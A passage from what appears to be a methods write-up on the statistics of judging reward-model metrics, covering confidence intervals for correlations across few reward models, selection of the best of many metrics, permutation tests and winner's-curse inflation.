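because $z$ has a nearly normal distribution with a standard error of $1/\sqrt{n-3}$. For a correlation of 0.8 over nine reward models, $z$ is 1.10 and the standard error is 0.41, so the 95% interval for $z$ runs from 0.30 to 1.90. Transforming the ends back gives a correlation between 0.29 and 0.96.

| Number of reward models | 95% interval for a measured correlation of 0.8 |
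|---|---|
| 6 | −0.03 to 0.98 |
| 9 | 0.29 to 0.96 |
| 17 | 0.52 to 0.92 |
| 30 | 0.62 to 0.90 |
| 100 | 0.72 to 0.86 |

Across the interval for nine reward models, the measure could account for as little as 8% of the variation in policy quality or more than 90%. A team would need about 29 reward models to have an 80% chance of showing that a measure with a true correlation of 0.8 has a correlation above 0.5. At 3,000 dollars per run, that would cost 87,000 dollars, not counting repeated seeds.

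More prompts or votes do not narrow this interval much, because they only measure the same nine reward models more precisely. The calculation also treats the reward models as independent, but the nine that Frick and colleagues compared through human votes include two each from the Athene, InternLM2 and Skywork series. Reward models from one series probably share data and methods, so the real uncertainty is likely larger than for nine unrelated ones.

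### Choosing the best of many metrics

The uncertainty grows further when researchers try many metrics and report the best one. Frick and colleagues calculated 74 correlations with the same nine outcomes, using five metrics on each of five benchmarks and seven metrics on each of seven categories of human votes.

If all the metrics were useless and independent of each other, the best of five would still have a median correlation of 0.42 across nine reward models. The median would be 0.63 for the best of 20 and 0.76 for the best of 74. The published correlation for accuracy on human votes is 0.77.

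The result may still be real, because the 74 metrics overlap heavily and so amount to far fewer independent attempts, and accuracy is the metric most people would have tried first. The later step from 0.77 to 0.80, which came from giving more weight to weaker categories, is more doubtful. Frick and colleagues report that weaker categories predicted better for nearly every metric, but all those comparisons use the same nine policies, so they are not separate confirmations.

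A permutation test accounts for the number of metrics the team tried. The team shuffles the nine policy scores among the reward models, recalculates every correlation, and records the largest. It repeats this several thousand times. The share of shuffles in which the largest correlation is at least as high as the published one estimates the probability of such a result if no metric works. Shuffling the scores preserves the overlap between the metrics, so the test doesn't assume they are independent. The test has to include every metric the team tried, even those it abandoned.

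The choice of analysis can matter as much as the choice of metric. In Wang and colleagues' planned analysis, the covariance forecast explained more of the size of the changes than deletion prices did. In an unplanned analysis that left out length and used one coefficient for all four formatting features, deletion prices explained 69% and the covariance forecast 38%. Researchers who chose their analysis after seeing the data could have concluded that either method was better.

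The same effect inflates the score of whichever candidate ranks first. If 20 equally good candidates have accuracy scores with independent errors and a standard error of 2 points each, the top score will be about 3.7 points too high on average. A team that screens a long list should therefore score the leading candidates again on fresh prompts and compare them using only the new results.
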